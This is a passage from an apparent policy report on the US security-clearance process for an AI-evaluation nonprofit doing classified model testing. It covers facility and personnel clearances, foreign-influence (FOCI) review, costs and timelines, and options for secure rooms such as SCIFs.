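- DD Form 441, the security agreement between the organisation and the government;
- written appointments of the security officer and the insider threat official;
- any exclusion resolutions;
- a chart of any organisations that control it.

The organisation also needs a CAGE code, the government's identifier for suppliers, and should get one before the process begins.

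Once DCSA has reviewed and approved the package, it opens an online security questionnaire for each officer or director who needs a clearance. They must submit the questionnaires by Day 45, so a slow review leaves the evaluator less time to complete them. The 2021 handbook allowed up to 14 more days for fingerprints, but according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA now wants those by Day 45 too, and it counts weekends and holidays. A DCSA representative also visits for an orientation meeting to go through the organisation's security duties and check proof of citizenship.

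Most packages fail the first time. According to DCSA's December 2025 newsletter, cited in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, DCSA receives roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them because something is missing or incomplete. Government officials told MITRE that more than half of first submissions contain errors or gaps, and the companies MITRE spoke to did not dispute it. In 2023 DCSA put the rejection rate for clearance packages at 70%, with an average of 2.5 submissions each. The difference between DCSA's two rates doesn't show an improvement, because the newer one counts returned packages rather than rejected ones and combines package types that DCSA had counted separately.

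The newsletter blames three parts of the package:

- ownership charts, because companies send a chart of their staff when DCSA wants a chart of the companies above them;
- vague answers on Standard Form 328, especially about foreign contracts;
- lists of key management personnel that contradict the governance documents.

A nonprofit with no parent can produce the chart in minutes. Its bylaws are a bigger risk, because DCSA will compare them with the list, and many nonprofits have bylaws that create offices nobody has filled for years or give powers to "members" who no longer exist. An evaluator that has tested models for a foreign government should also explain that contract carefully on the form.

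Companies complained to MITRE that DCSA points out some errors in the package, waits for corrections and then finds others. This frustrates everyone, but it is worst for newcomers, who have no earlier package to copy. DARPA has paid two companies to build software that guides applicants through the paperwork in plain English, much as tax software does, with pilot tests planned for 2026.

If a corrected package still has the same defects, DCSA stops the process. Under DCSA's 2023 procedures, the sponsor must then request a new package but does not have to repeat the sponsorship request. The evaluator avoids repeating the hardest step but still needs a sponsor willing to ask again.

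### Interim clearances and processing time

DCSA can issue an interim facility clearance while the full investigations continue. The regulation leaves this to DCSA's sole discretion and sets no criteria. The 2021 handbook gives three conditions: no unmitigated foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI), key management personnel with at least interim clearances, and a completed orientation meeting.

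Before an organisation can receive a final facility clearance, every officer or director who needs a personal clearance must hold a final one at the same level. The organisation must also have resolved any changes that would affect the decision. A nonprofit should therefore avoid electing a new chair while its clearance is pending.

DCSA withdraws an organisation's interim clearance if the organisation cannot or will not complete the remaining steps. If a key manager loses an interim personnel clearance, the organisation must remove that person from the post or lose its own interim clearance.

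DCSA's public guidance, as quoted in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, is that it is "unable to provide a timeline" because of the many variables. According to figures the guide takes from DCSA's fiscal 2027 budget request, the agency issued 1,132 facility clearances in fiscal 2025 and had 247 cases pending. Earlier counts of pending cases were 307 and 482. The queue seems to be shrinking, but these counts don't show how long any case has waited.

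The best measurement of how long a facility clearance takes comes from one large defence company, which told MITRE that clearing an additional site took a little more than seven months on average, ranging from one to 17 months. That company already had a clearance, cleared managers and staff who knew the forms. A new evaluator has none of these, but it has a much simpler structure to check.

DCSA wants to vet organisations much faster. Its strategic execution plan (DCSA, 2026) sets a target of 14 calendar days from receiving the package in 90% of cases, and 30 days in the rest. Meeting the target depends partly on the NI2 computer system, which DCSA plans to have fully working by the end of September 2027. *Getting a Facility Clearance* cites a later date from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which expects the part of NI2 that handles facility clearances in fiscal 2028.

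Even if DCSA meets the target, the officers' background investigations could take months longer. It is also hard to tell how often faulty paperwork delays the start of those investigations. ClearanceJobs, a news site for cleared workers, reports that when participants at a meeting asked DCSA how many initial requests it sends back, DCSA replied, in effect, that the data probably exists but it would first have to define what to count.

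DCSA's *NISP Notification* says that DCSA defers issuing facility clearances when government funding lapses, unless the contract supports activities that continue through a shutdown. To get an exception, the contracting office must send a formal request, signed by a senior official, that explains the compelling need. An agency is less likely to do that for an outside check on an AI model than for a weapons programme.

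### Duties after the clearance

A cleared organisation has to run a permanent security programme. It must brief cleared employees when they start, give them refresher training, and debrief them when their access ends. It must also have an insider threat programme to gather and report information that suggests an employee might misuse access. At a 30-person nonprofit, the insider threat programme could be a modest set of written procedures, but someone has to collect information about colleagues, which may conflict with an informal research culture.

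At least once a year, the organisation must inspect itself and write a formal report of what it found and how it fixed any problems. The senior management official then certifies in writing to DCSA that the inspection took place, that the other key management personnel know the results, and that management fully supports the security programme.

DCSA also carries out its own reviews. According to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), Defense Department guidance calls for a review every 12 months at sites that hold classified material or operate under a FOCI agreement, and every 18 months elsewhere. At a small site with no classified material, one official can finish the review in a day. DCSA completed 4,634 reviews in fiscal 2025. By its own count, more than 99% of those it rated earned "satisfactory" or better, so a careful small evaluator has little reason to worry about a review.

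In practice the reviews may come less often than that. *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that DCSA's reviews cover about 49% of the 9,370 facilities that need an annual assessment. A single centre remotely supervises about 5,000 facilities with no classified material on site, and it would probably also supervise an evaluator whose reviewers work elsewhere. In all 12 of GAO's focus groups, DCSA's regional staff said that the centre was understaffed and that industry was dissatisfied with it. An evaluator with an urgent question, such as one about a reviewer's notes, could wait a while for an answer.

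Government inspections can conflict with an evaluator's duty to keep AI developers' material confidential, a problem that ordinary contractors may not have. During a review, DCSA may examine all areas and containers under the organisation's control, and the organisation must hand over relevant personnel and security records when officials investigate. An evaluator that holds a developer's unreleased model or internal documents under a strict confidentiality agreement should make sure the agreement allows for government inspections, or store the material separately from its classified work.

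The organisation must also report security violations. DCSA recorded 815 in fiscal 2025, and contractors reported most of these themselves. Many were "data spills", in which classified information ends up on an unclassified system. A reviewer who types a classified test result into an ordinary laptop would cause one.

The organisation must also report changes to its key management personnel, its sites and its foreign ties. ISOO's *NISPPAC Public Meeting Report* (2026) says an industry representative asked for more time than the strict 30 days now allowed for significant changes in foreign influence. Six of MITRE's interviewees said that once a company submits a change, the reporting system blocks further changes until DCSA approves the first, which can take from a few days to more than a year. Some companies save up their changes to avoid being locked out, so DCSA hears about them late. A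 nonprofit that elects directors every year and regularly takes on new donors could face this delay often.

### Losing the clearance

A facility clearance has no expiry date, but DCSA can end it once the organisation no longer needs classified access. The regulation does not specify how long DCSA should wait. A government training guide sets the limit at 12 months without classified work or evidence of bidding for it, though MITRE found that the guide cites no authority for that period. Companies told MITRE that practice varies by region, and that one DCSA representative might allow extra time while another gives 30 days' notice.

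MITRE recommends extending the period to five years. That would suit AI evaluators, since an agency might want outside help with one important model and then not again for two years. Under current practice, an evaluator with such irregular work would have to keep bidding for classified contracts to stay eligible, or repeat the clearance process.

DCSA has other measures for organisations that break the rules. It can invalidate a clearance, which bars the organisation from new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the contracting office agrees. If the organisation can't or won't fix the problem, DCSA can revoke the clearance. Both are rare. *Getting a Facility Clearance* reports that DCSA logged 24 invalidations and no revocations in fiscal 2025. A well-run evaluator is much more likely to lose its clearance for lack of work than for misconduct. When a clearance ends, the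 organisation must return its classified material or dispose of it as DCSA instructs.

### The example evaluator

Suppose DCSA has accepted a cleared contractor's request to sponsor the hypothetical nonprofit for a Secret facility clearance. The nonprofit has seven directors, one of whom is also its executive director, and its four reviewers will read classified material only at the contractor's site.

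| Person | Role in the clearance | Needs a Secret clearance? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive director, also a director | Senior management official | Yes |
| Operations manager | Facility security officer and insider threat official | Yes |
| Board chair | Other key management personnel | Probably |
| Five other directors | Excluded by board resolution, if DCSA agrees | No |
| Four reviewers | Do the classified work | Yes, but the facility clearance does not wait for them |

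Seven people would therefore need personnel clearances, and three of them would have to be cleared before DCSA could grant the facility clearance. If DCSA refused to exclude the other five directors, that number would rise to eight, and the facility clearance would have to wait for the slowest investigation.

For the timeline, suppose that the welcome email arrives on 4 January 2027 and none of the seven people already has a clearance. Suppose also that DCSA takes 14 days, its target, to review each package, the officers' clearances take six months from the day they submit their questionnaires, and the final paperwork takes two weeks. The timeline excludes any delay caused by the foreign donor, which could add months.

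| Step | Package accepted first time | Package returned once |
|---|---|---|
| Welcome email (Day 1) | 4 January 2027 | 4 January 2027 |
| Nonprofit submits package | 22 January | 22 January |
| DCSA returns package | – | 5 February |
| Nonprofit submits corrections | – | 19 February |
| DCSA approves package | 5 February | 5 March |
| Questionnaires and fingerprints submitted | 17 February | 17 March |
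| Orientation meeting | March | April |
| Last of the three clearances arrives | 17 August | 17 September |
| Final facility clearance | 31 August | 1 October |

Day 20 falls on Saturday 23 January, so the nonprofit submits its package on Friday 22 January. Questionnaires are due on Day 45, 17 February. If DCSA returns the package, the nonprofit will be unable to meet that date and should agree a new one with DCSA in advance.

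The process takes about eight months if all goes well and nine if DCSA returns the package once, plus the time it took to find a sponsor. This estimate depends most on the assumption that the officers' clearances take six months. If they took a year, the final facility clearance would arrive in early 2028 even with a perfect package. An interim clearance might let the work begin much earlier, but the nonprofit could not promise the contractor a date.

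Most of the yearly cost is staff time. MITRE notes that the security officer need not be full-time. It gives no salary for that job, but its range of $119,000 to $164,000 for a full-time information system security manager is a reasonable stand-in. The other figures below are assumptions: the operations manager spends half her time on security, the executive director spends 5% of hers, each reviewer spends four of 230 working days on training and reporting, and the executive director and the reviewers each earn $200,000.

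| Item | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Half of the operations manager's post | $59,500–82,000 |
| 5% of the executive director's time | $10,000 |
| Sixteen days of reviewers' time | $14,000 |
| Benefits and payroll taxes at 30% | $25,000–32,000 |
| Total | about $109,000–138,000 |

That comes to roughly $27,000 to $35,000 a year for each reviewer with access. If the security work took only a quarter of the operations manager's time, the total would fall to about $70,000 to $85,000. It would rise sharply if the nonprofit processed classified information on its own computers, because it would also need a qualified security manager for those systems.

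A 30-person nonprofit could probably afford this for a steady programme of classified reviews. It would be poor value for a single review lasting a few weeks, because most of the cost is fixed.

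## Foreign donors, foreign incorporation and non-citizen staff

The timeline for the hypothetical nonprofit left out its foreign donor, who supplies 25% of its income. Before clearing the nonprofit, DCSA must decide whether the donor, or any other foreign tie, puts it under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). FOCI matters because a foreign backer could press an evaluator to hand over classified test questions or soften a finding. An organisation under FOCI normally stays ineligible for clearance until it takes steps that satisfy DCSA.

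### The FOCI test

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, an organisation is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct or decide issues affecting its management or operations in a way that could lead to unauthorised access to classified information or harm its work on a classified contract. The power can come from ownership, a contract, influence over who joins the board, or other means, and it counts even if it has never been used. A foreign donor's unused veto over the choice of executive director could therefore put an evaluator under FOCI.

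"Foreign interest" covers foreign governments, organisations formed under foreign law, and anyone who is not a US citizen or national. A director with a green card is therefore a foreign interest, however long they have lived in the US.

An evaluator would be unwise to rely on the argument that a private donor falls outside the regulation's passage on indirect and unused power. That passage mentions only foreign governments, but the parallel rule for agencies, eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, uses "foreign interest" throughout.

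DCSA weighs eight factors together:

- any record of espionage against US targets;
- any record of enforcement action for transferring technology without permission;
- the record of compliance with US laws, contracts and agreements;
- the type and sensitivity of the information the organisation would see;
- the source, nature and extent of the foreign tie;
- any security agreements between the United States and the foreign country;
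- any ownership or control by a foreign government;
- anything else that shows a foreign interest could control or influence the organisation.

These factors can concern the donor and the donor's government as well as the evaluator. The regulation gives no weights or cut-offs, so identical grants from a British family foundation and a Chinese technology company could lead to opposite results.

### Standard Form 328

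Organisations disclose their foreign ties on Standard Form 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). It has nine yes-or-no questions, and every "yes" requires supporting documents. The thresholds below come from the May 2025 edition. GSA's download page for the form, *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2026), lists a February 2026 revision, so an evaluator should check the thresholds against it before filing.

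A nonprofit is most likely to answer yes to these questions:

- **Question 3, board and managers:** any foreign person sits on the board or holds a management position.
- **Question 4, control:** a foreign person has the power to control appointments or direct any of the organisation's decisions, whether or not the person uses it.
- **Question 5, agreements:** the organisation has any contract, grant, understanding or other arrangement with a foreign person.
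- **Question 6, debts:** it owes money or has other obligations to a foreign person, or to a US lender that a foreign person owns or controls.
- **Question 7, income:** in the last fiscal year it received at least 5% of its income from one foreign person, or at least 15% from all foreign persons combined.
- **Question 8, outside posts:** one of its directors or managers also works for, advises or represents a foreign person.

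Questions 1 and 2 concern foreign shareholders and the organisation's own stakes in foreign bodies, so a standalone nonprofit can usually answer no to both. Question 9 covers any other means of foreign influence.

Question 5 covers foreign arrangements of any size, so almost every organisation has something to report. Sponsoring an employee's visa counts, as does testing a model for a foreign government. An organisation with many small arrangements can often summarise them by country, but it must fully identify foreign suppliers of services such as computing, recruitment, accounting and legal advice. Nonprofits must also break down any foreign membership by country and describe any special rights those members hold, while universities must count their foreign students and faculty.

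The form applies its foreign income threshold to the total from all countries. *Foreign Ownership Control and Influence (FOCI), and Foreign Ownership Compliance* (Morris, 2026), a law firm briefing for small businesses, reports that the government cut this threshold from 30% to 15%, but wrongly describes the new figure as a limit for each country. An evaluator with 8% of its income from Britain and 8% from Canada must answer yes, because the total is 16%.

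A donor with an American address can still count as foreign. The form takes its definition of "foreign person" from the rules on foreign investment, which FindLaw reproduces. The definition covers any organisation that a foreign person controls or could control, so it includes a Delaware foundation that a foreign billionaire controls.

If an organisation answers "yes" to a question on the form, DCSA must still judge how much the foreign tie matters, whether it creates a risk and what would reduce that risk. The answer alone is not a finding of FOCI. A false or incomplete answer is more dangerous than a "yes", because the organisation can lose its clearance, and knowingly lying on the form is a crime.

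### Remedies for foreign ties

The regulations separate remedies for foreign ownership from remedies for other kinds of influence. DCSA can combine them or accept other measures that work equally well.

| Foreign tie | Possible remedy |
|---|---|
| A large share of income from abroad | Find other funders, reduce the foreign income, or show that the organisation could survive without it |
| A grant or contract that gives a foreign party a say | Amend or end the agreement |
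| Foreign debt | Repay or renegotiate it |
| Influence over the board or management without ownership | Special board resolutions, security duties for particular directors, or a senior committee to oversee classified work |
| Foreign staff or projects close to classified work | Separate the unit that does the classified work |
| A shareholder who cannot appoint a director | A board resolution that shuts the shareholder out of classified information |
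| A minority shareholder entitled to a board seat | A security control agreement, with at least one cleared outside director |
| A foreign owner in control | A special security agreement, a proxy agreement or a voting trust |

Three kinds of agreement apply to controlling owners. A special security agreement lets the owner keep a minority of board seats, but the organisation may need a separate government finding before it can access Top Secret and other especially sensitive information. Under a proxy agreement, the owner transfers its voting rights to cleared US citizens approved by the government and keeps a say over only a few matters, such as selling or dissolving the organisation. A voting trust also transfers legal title to the shares. According to DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements*, all three expire after five years.

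These agreements fit nonprofits badly because they deal with voting shares. DCSA's examples are a British national with 10% of a company's voting stock and a Danish corporation with 25%. A nonprofit has no stock, so a proxy holder would have no shares to vote. A foreign charity that founded one may instead control it through a bylaw that lets the charity appoint the board. DCSA customises its agreements, so it might accept a transfer of the appointment right to cleared US citizens, but the nonprofit would have to negotiate that change to a template meant for companies.

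Unlike a shareholder, whose money is already in the company, a foreign donor can put pressure on a nonprofit because it can stop giving next year. Changing the bylaws doesn't remove that pressure, so other income is very important. But a nonprofit whose only foreign tie is a donor without formal rights may need only the lighter remedies. It could then avoid the outside directors, permanent security committee and yearly compliance reports that come with the ownership agreements.

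If an organisation cannot or will not remove its FOCI, its only option is limited eligibility for a single contract. DCSA can grant this in exceptional circumstances if the contracting office confirms that access is essential and the United States has an industrial security agreement with the country concerned. DCSA can waive the need for an agreement in extraordinary cases. Under limited eligibility, the organisation's key managers, apart from the security officer, may be citizens of that country if its government vouches for them. This could suit a US nonprofit with a British executive director if an agency needed its help enough to confirm that access was essential.

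Public accounts of a research nonprofit going through a FOCI review are hard to find, if any exist. One reason may be that the government withholds the forms from freedom of information requests when organisations submit them in confidence. No FOCI record seems to be public even for Fraunhofer USA, a research nonprofit that Germany's Fraunhofer-Gesellschaft set up in 1994. Fraunhofer USA's *Focus 2024* (2024) describes it as independently incorporated. An evaluator therefore has no obvious precedent to follow and should ask DCSA what it would accept before giving up a major grant.

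### Two outcomes for the 25% donor

Suppose the nonprofit had $8 million in income last fiscal year, including $2 million from its foreign donor. It must answer yes to question 5, because it has a grant agreement, and to both parts of question 7. The outcome depends largely on who the donor is and what the agreement allows.

In the favourable case, the donor is a British foundation that has made an unrestricted three-year grant and has no say over the board, the staff or the research. DCSA might find no FOCI. If it did have concerns, a board resolution and proof that the nonprofit could survive without the grant might satisfy it. A $2 million reserve, for example, would replace the grant for a year.

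The nonprofit would not have to get below the form's thresholds, which trigger disclosure rather than rejection. If the grant stayed the same, the nonprofit would need more than $5.3 million in new US income to bring the donor's share below 15%, and more than $32 million to bring it below 5%. If the grant shrank and nobody replaced the lost money, it would have to fall below about $1.06 million to get under the 15% threshold and about $316,000 to get under the 5% threshold.

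In the unfavourable case, the donor is a company partly owned by a foreign government with a record of espionage against the United States. It renews the grant each year and must approve the nonprofit's research plan and choice of executive director. The nonprofit must also answer yes to question 4, and DCSA would probably find that it is under FOCI. Removing the approval rights and separating the reviewers from other staff would help, but the donor could still threaten to withdraw a quarter of the budget every year. DCSA might insist on a large cut in the donor's share of the budget. The nonprofit could appeal, find other funders, or choose between the donor and the clearance. Losing the donor would cost it roughly 15 to 18 times as much each year as its security programme does.

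A straightforward review need not delay the final clearance. According to Morris, DCSA handles about 2,000 FOCI cases a year and aims to process them within 120 days. A 120-day review that began when DCSA approved the nonprofit's package on 5 February 2027 would end on 5 June, before the last officer's clearance in August. But DCSA could not issue an interim clearance while any FOCI remained unresolved, and negotiations with an unwilling donor could last much longer.

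DCSA may also become much busier. In May 2026 the Defense Department proposed extending FOCI reviews to its unclassified contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, except those for commercial products and services, according to DLA Piper's *DoD proposes major expansion of FOCI requirements to uncleared contractors* (2026). Morris expects the change to produce about 41,000 cases a year. The proposal would also make the donor an issue for an evaluator that wanted only a large unclassified contract.

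### An evaluator based in London

An AI evaluation organisation based in London cannot get a US facility clearance, even if its government is a US ally and its funding is American, because it is neither formed under US law nor located in the United States. Opening a branch in San Francisco would not help, because the branch would legally be part of the same British organisation.

The evaluator could set up a separate US nonprofit with its own board and US citizens in the required security posts. But the London organisation would be a foreign interest, and if it could appoint the US board or direct the work, DCSA would probably find FOCI. The two organisations generally could not share an address. DCSA could also require separate email and computer networks, and a plan for any shared services. American reviewers could not discuss classified results with their London colleagues, which would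 remove much of the benefit of belonging to the same group.

Under 31 C.F.R. § 800.220, an organisation formed abroad can avoid being classed as a "foreign entity" if US nationals ultimately own most of its equity. A charity has no equity, so one formed in London cannot use this exception even if all its trustees and donors are American.

The London evaluator might instead work as a foreign subcontractor, using a British clearance. According to DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities*, a cleared US contractor can ask DCSA to verify a foreign company's facility clearance through the two governments. The contractor needs an export authorisation before it negotiates or awards the subcontract, and must have the clearance reverified every year. DCSA describes this as typical for work done abroad. The evaluator would still need British officials to clear it and US officials to agree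 to release the information.

### Reviewers who are not US citizens

Non-citizens, including permanent residents, cannot get security clearances. A US nonprofit can still employ them and hold a facility clearance, as long as it keeps them away from classified information. DCSA may require a technology control plan, with measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas.

The only exception in the regulation that would suit an AI reviewer is a limited access authorization, which lets a non-citizen see specified information, up to Secret, for one programme or project. The person must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a particular government contract, and there must be no cleared or clearable US citizen readily available. An expert in detecting scheming by AI models might meet the first condition, but the second gets harder to meet as more Americans learn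 the same skills.

The employer must first get either an export licence or a written decision that the government may disclose the information to the person. The official responsible for the contract then endorses a DD Form 3134, the application for the authorisation. If DCSA approves it, the reviewer goes through a Tier 5 background investigation, the kind used for Top Secret clearances, even though the authorisation only allows access up to Secret. Non-citizens cannot get temporary access while they wait.

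The regulation excludes several kinds of information from these authorisations:

- Top Secret information;
- Restricted Data, and nuclear weapons information formerly in that category;
- intelligence information;
- communications security information, such as encryption keys;
- anything that US officials have not approved for release to the person's own country, or have barred from foreign disclosure;
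- information from other governments, although DCSA's guidance allows access if the government that supplied it consents in writing;
- NATO information, except for citizens of NATO countries working on a specific NATO contract.

These exclusions cover much of the classified evidence that an AI reviewer would want, including intelligence reports on how hostile states use AI and tests that contain nuclear weapons data. They may also cover the NSA's cyber benchmark, if it draws on intelligence. A British reviewer could perhaps work with a Secret test set that CAISI had written without such material. For a project lasting a few weeks, though, the evaluator would do better to assign a US citizen and have the British reviewer design unclassified tests.

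## Clearing the individual reviewers and finding them a secure place to work

The hypothetical nonprofit needs a facility clearance. Its four reviewers also need personnel clearances and a room where the government allows classified work.

### The personnel clearance

One of the four reviewers is a US citizen who has never held a clearance and will score a model against a Secret test set. Her employer, the nonprofit, has to start the clearance process. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, it must first determine that access is essential to her tasks on a classified contract. It must also keep its requests to the minimum number of people, and it may not build up a "cache" of cleared employees. It could therefore justify clearing the four reviewers, but probably not a fifth who might help in a busy month.

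An employer can apply for security clearances only for its own employees and consultants. A professor who advises the nonprofit for free is neither, because a consultant must be under contract and paid directly. A paid consultant can see classified information only on the hiring contractor's premises or during an authorised classified visit.

The reviewer then completes Standard Form 86 (SF 86), the questionnaire for national security positions, in DCSA's online system. Jones's employer guide, *How to Sponsor an Employee for a Clearance*, gives the form's length as 136 pages, and candidates can spend hours reconstructing a decade of addresses and finding people to verify them. The nonprofit's security officer checks that the answers are complete but may not use them for any other purpose. That restriction matters at a 30-person organisation where the security officer is also the operations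 manager and may have a say in the reviewer's pay.

Mistakes at this stage cause shorter delays than mistakes in the facility clearance package. The Performance Accountability Council, which oversees vetting reform, reports that investigators returned 2.9% of cases across government in the third quarter of fiscal 2026 (*Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*, 2026). Returns took an average of 12.5 days to resolve.

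DCSA next investigates the reviewer through record checks and, where necessary, interviews. A Top Secret clearance requires a more extensive investigation than a Secret one, and some agencies add a polygraph. Officials then adjudicate the case by weighing the results against 13 published guidelines on matters such as foreign influence, debt, drug use and outside activities. Many AI researchers have relatives, co-authors or former employers abroad. These ties don't rule out a clearance, but investigators will probably ask about them.

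A favourable decision at the Secret level would let her read the Secret test set once she has signed a nondisclosure agreement and someone has confirmed her need-to-know. To read Restricted Data or sensitive compartmented information, she would need a separate decision from the agency responsible for that category.

### How long it takes

ClearanceJobs reports the latest figures that DCSA has given for contractors' first clearances. They are averages over all cases.

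| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the case | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Adjudication | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

The Performance Accountability Council's official government-wide figures for the second quarter of fiscal 2026 are much lower, at 85 days for Secret and 148 for Top Secret, against targets of 40 and 75. Those figures leave out the slowest 10% of cases. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) points out that they also mix contractors with civil servants and a very large number of military recruits. An evaluator should plan around the contractor figures.

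Older statistics on clearance wait times are unreliable. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025) found that 86% of the timeliness data it analysed was inaccurate, and that much of what the government reported for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait. Agencies said they had corrected the main calculation error for data from fiscal 2025 onwards.

The Performance Accountability Council's reported time for the fastest 90% of Top Secret investigations fell from 157 days in late fiscal 2025 to 67 days in the third quarter of fiscal 2026. But the improvement may not last, because the council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026) shows that the number of pending cases at DCSA has been growing since January 2026.

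For the hypothetical nonprofit, investigation and adjudication at the Secret level take 176 days in total, close to the six months its timeline assumed for the three officers. If DCSA accepts the reviewers' cases alongside the officers' in February 2027, they could be ready in August. If the nonprofit has to wait for its facility clearance on 31 August and files the next day, an average case would finish in mid-March 2028.

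Clearances for intelligence work can take longer. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* gives job applicants an average of nine to 12 months and says an existing clearance may not shorten the wait. Those figures are for the agencies' own staff, so an evaluator that wants to check a benchmark built by the NSA should ask how long the NSA takes to approve contractors.

### Filing early and starting early

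An employer can apply for a clearance for someone it has not yet hired if it makes a written job offer and the candidate accepts in writing. The offer must say that the job will begin within 45 days of the government granting eligibility. A researcher could therefore stay in her current job during most of the wait. The nonprofit would have to reserve money for her salary without knowing the start date, which is hard to do on a one-year grant.

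While the investigation continues, DCSA can also grant temporary eligibility, which people in the field still call an interim clearance. It can do so only if it has no adverse information that calls the reviewer's eligibility into question. Temporary eligibility lasts at most a year unless DCSA approves an extension. DCSA can withdraw it if damaging information turns up, and the reviewer cannot appeal.

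A temporary Secret clearance would be enough for an ordinary Secret test set, but not for Restricted Data, communications security information or NATO information, all of which require a final Secret decision. A reviewer who will test models on nuclear weapons questions therefore has to wait for the full process.

The Performance Accountability Council estimates that about 80% of people in vetting can start work before a final decision. That figure includes people starting jobs with no classified access, so it doesn't measure an evaluator's chance of getting an interim clearance. It is also based on data from only about half of agencies.

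### Continuous vetting and changes of employer

DCSA now relies on continuous vetting of cleared reviewers, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records run for as long as a person is eligible. Reviewers used to be reinvestigated every few years, but DCSA stopped offering those periodic reinvestigations, with a few exceptions, at the end of June 2026. About 984,000 people in industry are enrolled in continuous vetting, according to ClearanceJobs. Reviewers must also report foreign travel, which researchers who attend international conferences will have to do regularly.

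If the reviewer leaves the nonprofit, her access ends, but the government's decision that she is eligible can remain valid. A new employer with a facility clearance and a classified contract can rely on it. The government must accept the earlier investigation if it was thorough enough for the new job, unless significant, unassessed adverse information has emerged. Transfers within the Defense Department take up to two days, according to the Performance Accountability Council. If her eligibility lapses while she is without a cleared job, she may need a new decision.

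Industry representatives told DCSA that an unresolved alert from continuous vetting can stop a person from moving to a new contract, and that they have no reliable timetable for getting it resolved. Meanwhile, the person may keep working in the old job with full access.

Hiring someone who is already cleared is by far the quickest way to fill a reviewer's post, since it can cut the wait from more than six months to days. But few people have both a current clearance and experience in specialties such as detecting scheming by AI models. An evaluator might do better to hire a cleared software tester and teach her the methods while its own specialists wait for clearance decisions.

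### Where a cleared reviewer can work

The nonprofit's facility clearance does not cover storage, which DCSA must approve separately. The reviewers have four main options.

| Workplace | What the evaluator needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A government or cleared contractor's site | Cleared reviewers and a host that accepts their need-to-know | The host controls the room, the computers and the schedule |
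| Its own document storage | DCSA approval and an approved safe, vault or secure room | Reviewers can read documents but cannot run a model |
| Its own classified computer system | Suitable space, a security manager and DCSA's authorisation of the system | High cost and continuous upkeep |
| A SCIF | Accreditation, which requires a government sponsor | Very high cost, often years of work |

The simplest option is to work at a host's site. The host confirms each visitor's clearance in a government database or through a letter from the visitor's employer. The person who will disclose the information decides whether the visitor needs to know it. Visitors follow the host's security rules while there.

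Under the regulation, a contractor can't make government staff who oversee an acquisition at its site give up control of their work product. The rule does not cover a nonprofit's reviewers, so if they work at a developer's site, or at the agency whose test they are checking, they should settle in advance who will hold their notes and who may read them.

To store classified material itself, the nonprofit would need a container approved by the General Services Administration, a vault, or a secure room built to federal standards. It would also have to check at the end of each working day that staff had locked everything away, and it would need a way to deter people from taking material out. Top Secret documents require numbered copies, a yearly inventory and two people to destroy each item. Reviewers must date and mark even their rough notes.

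DCSA now lets some contractors approve their own open storage areas, rooms where classified material can stay out of a safe. This won't help a newcomer, because DCSA must approve the first such room itself and the contractor needs a record of satisfactory security reviews.

Storage rules also limit what an evaluator can learn over time. It may generally keep classified material for two years after a contract ends, then must destroy it unless the contracting office agrees to a longer period. An evaluator that wants to compare a 2027 model's transcripts with those of its 2030 successor should therefore justify keeping the first set.

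### Building or sharing a SCIF

A sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF) is a room or building designed to resist break-ins, eavesdropping and electronic surveillance. Reviewers need one to work with sensitive compartmented information, but not with ordinary Secret or Top Secret documents. A Secret test set written by CAISI might therefore not require a SCIF, while a cyber benchmark that drew on the NSA's intelligence sources probably would.

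Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the average cost of building a SCIF between $350 and $1,000 per square foot. *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), from the consultancy Plante Moran, gives about $500 for larger facilities and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones, and warns that even modest projects can quickly reach $1 million or more. At $1,000 per square foot, a 600-square-foot room for four reviewers would cost $600,000, more than four times the top estimate for the nonprofit's yearly security programme. SamSearch's *Buildout of SCIF* (2025) summarises a Federal Emergency Management Agency notice for a SCIF in Virginia, estimated to cost $6 million to $8 million and take two years.

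All SCIF builders must be US citizens, and some need clearances. An update to the SCIF standard was due in 2025 and was expected to strengthen protection against signals that leak from electronic equipment. U.S. Congress' *Public Law 119-60* (2025) includes sections on estimating the cost of complying with the standard and on planning a single accreditation system for the intelligence agencies.

An evaluator cannot save time by building first and looking for a sponsor later. Accreditation starts in the planning phase, according to NAVFAC (2022), the Navy's construction command, and the facility cannot operate without it. *A look at the build-on-risk model*, by the SCIF builder Adamo Security, explains that the government has no obligation to accredit a room built without a sponsor. A nonprofit might then have spent its donors' money on a room it cannot use for classified work.

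Renting makes more sense for occasional reviews. Nooks, which has a flagship site in Colorado Springs, sells subscriptions to shared SCIF space, according to *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play* by Bryan Construction, which built the site. A subscriber still needs its own clearance, a classified contract and its agency's approval to use the space, which can be slow to get. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces* criticizes the government for approving commercial classified space separately for each customer and contract.

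The federation proposes a Defense Department pilot to open shared space to small businesses, universities and companies new to defence work. It cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44% named access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. *H.R. 6326*, a U.S. House bill, would require the department to plan for faster accreditation and to propose counting shared commercial facilities as valid workplaces for all types of classified work it authorises.

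In September 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, also announced about 50 mobile SCIFs for defence suppliers (Department of War, 2026). They come with computer systems and will go to places such as military bases and business advice centres. A nonprofit that tests models under a Defense Department contract might qualify to use them, but one that works only for Commerce would have a weaker claim.

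### Running a large model in a classified room

A reviewer who has to test a model with Secret questions needs more than a place to store documents. The model has to run on a system that the government has authorised for Secret information. She cannot type a Secret question into a commercial chatbot, because the question would travel over the internet to a company's ordinary computers.

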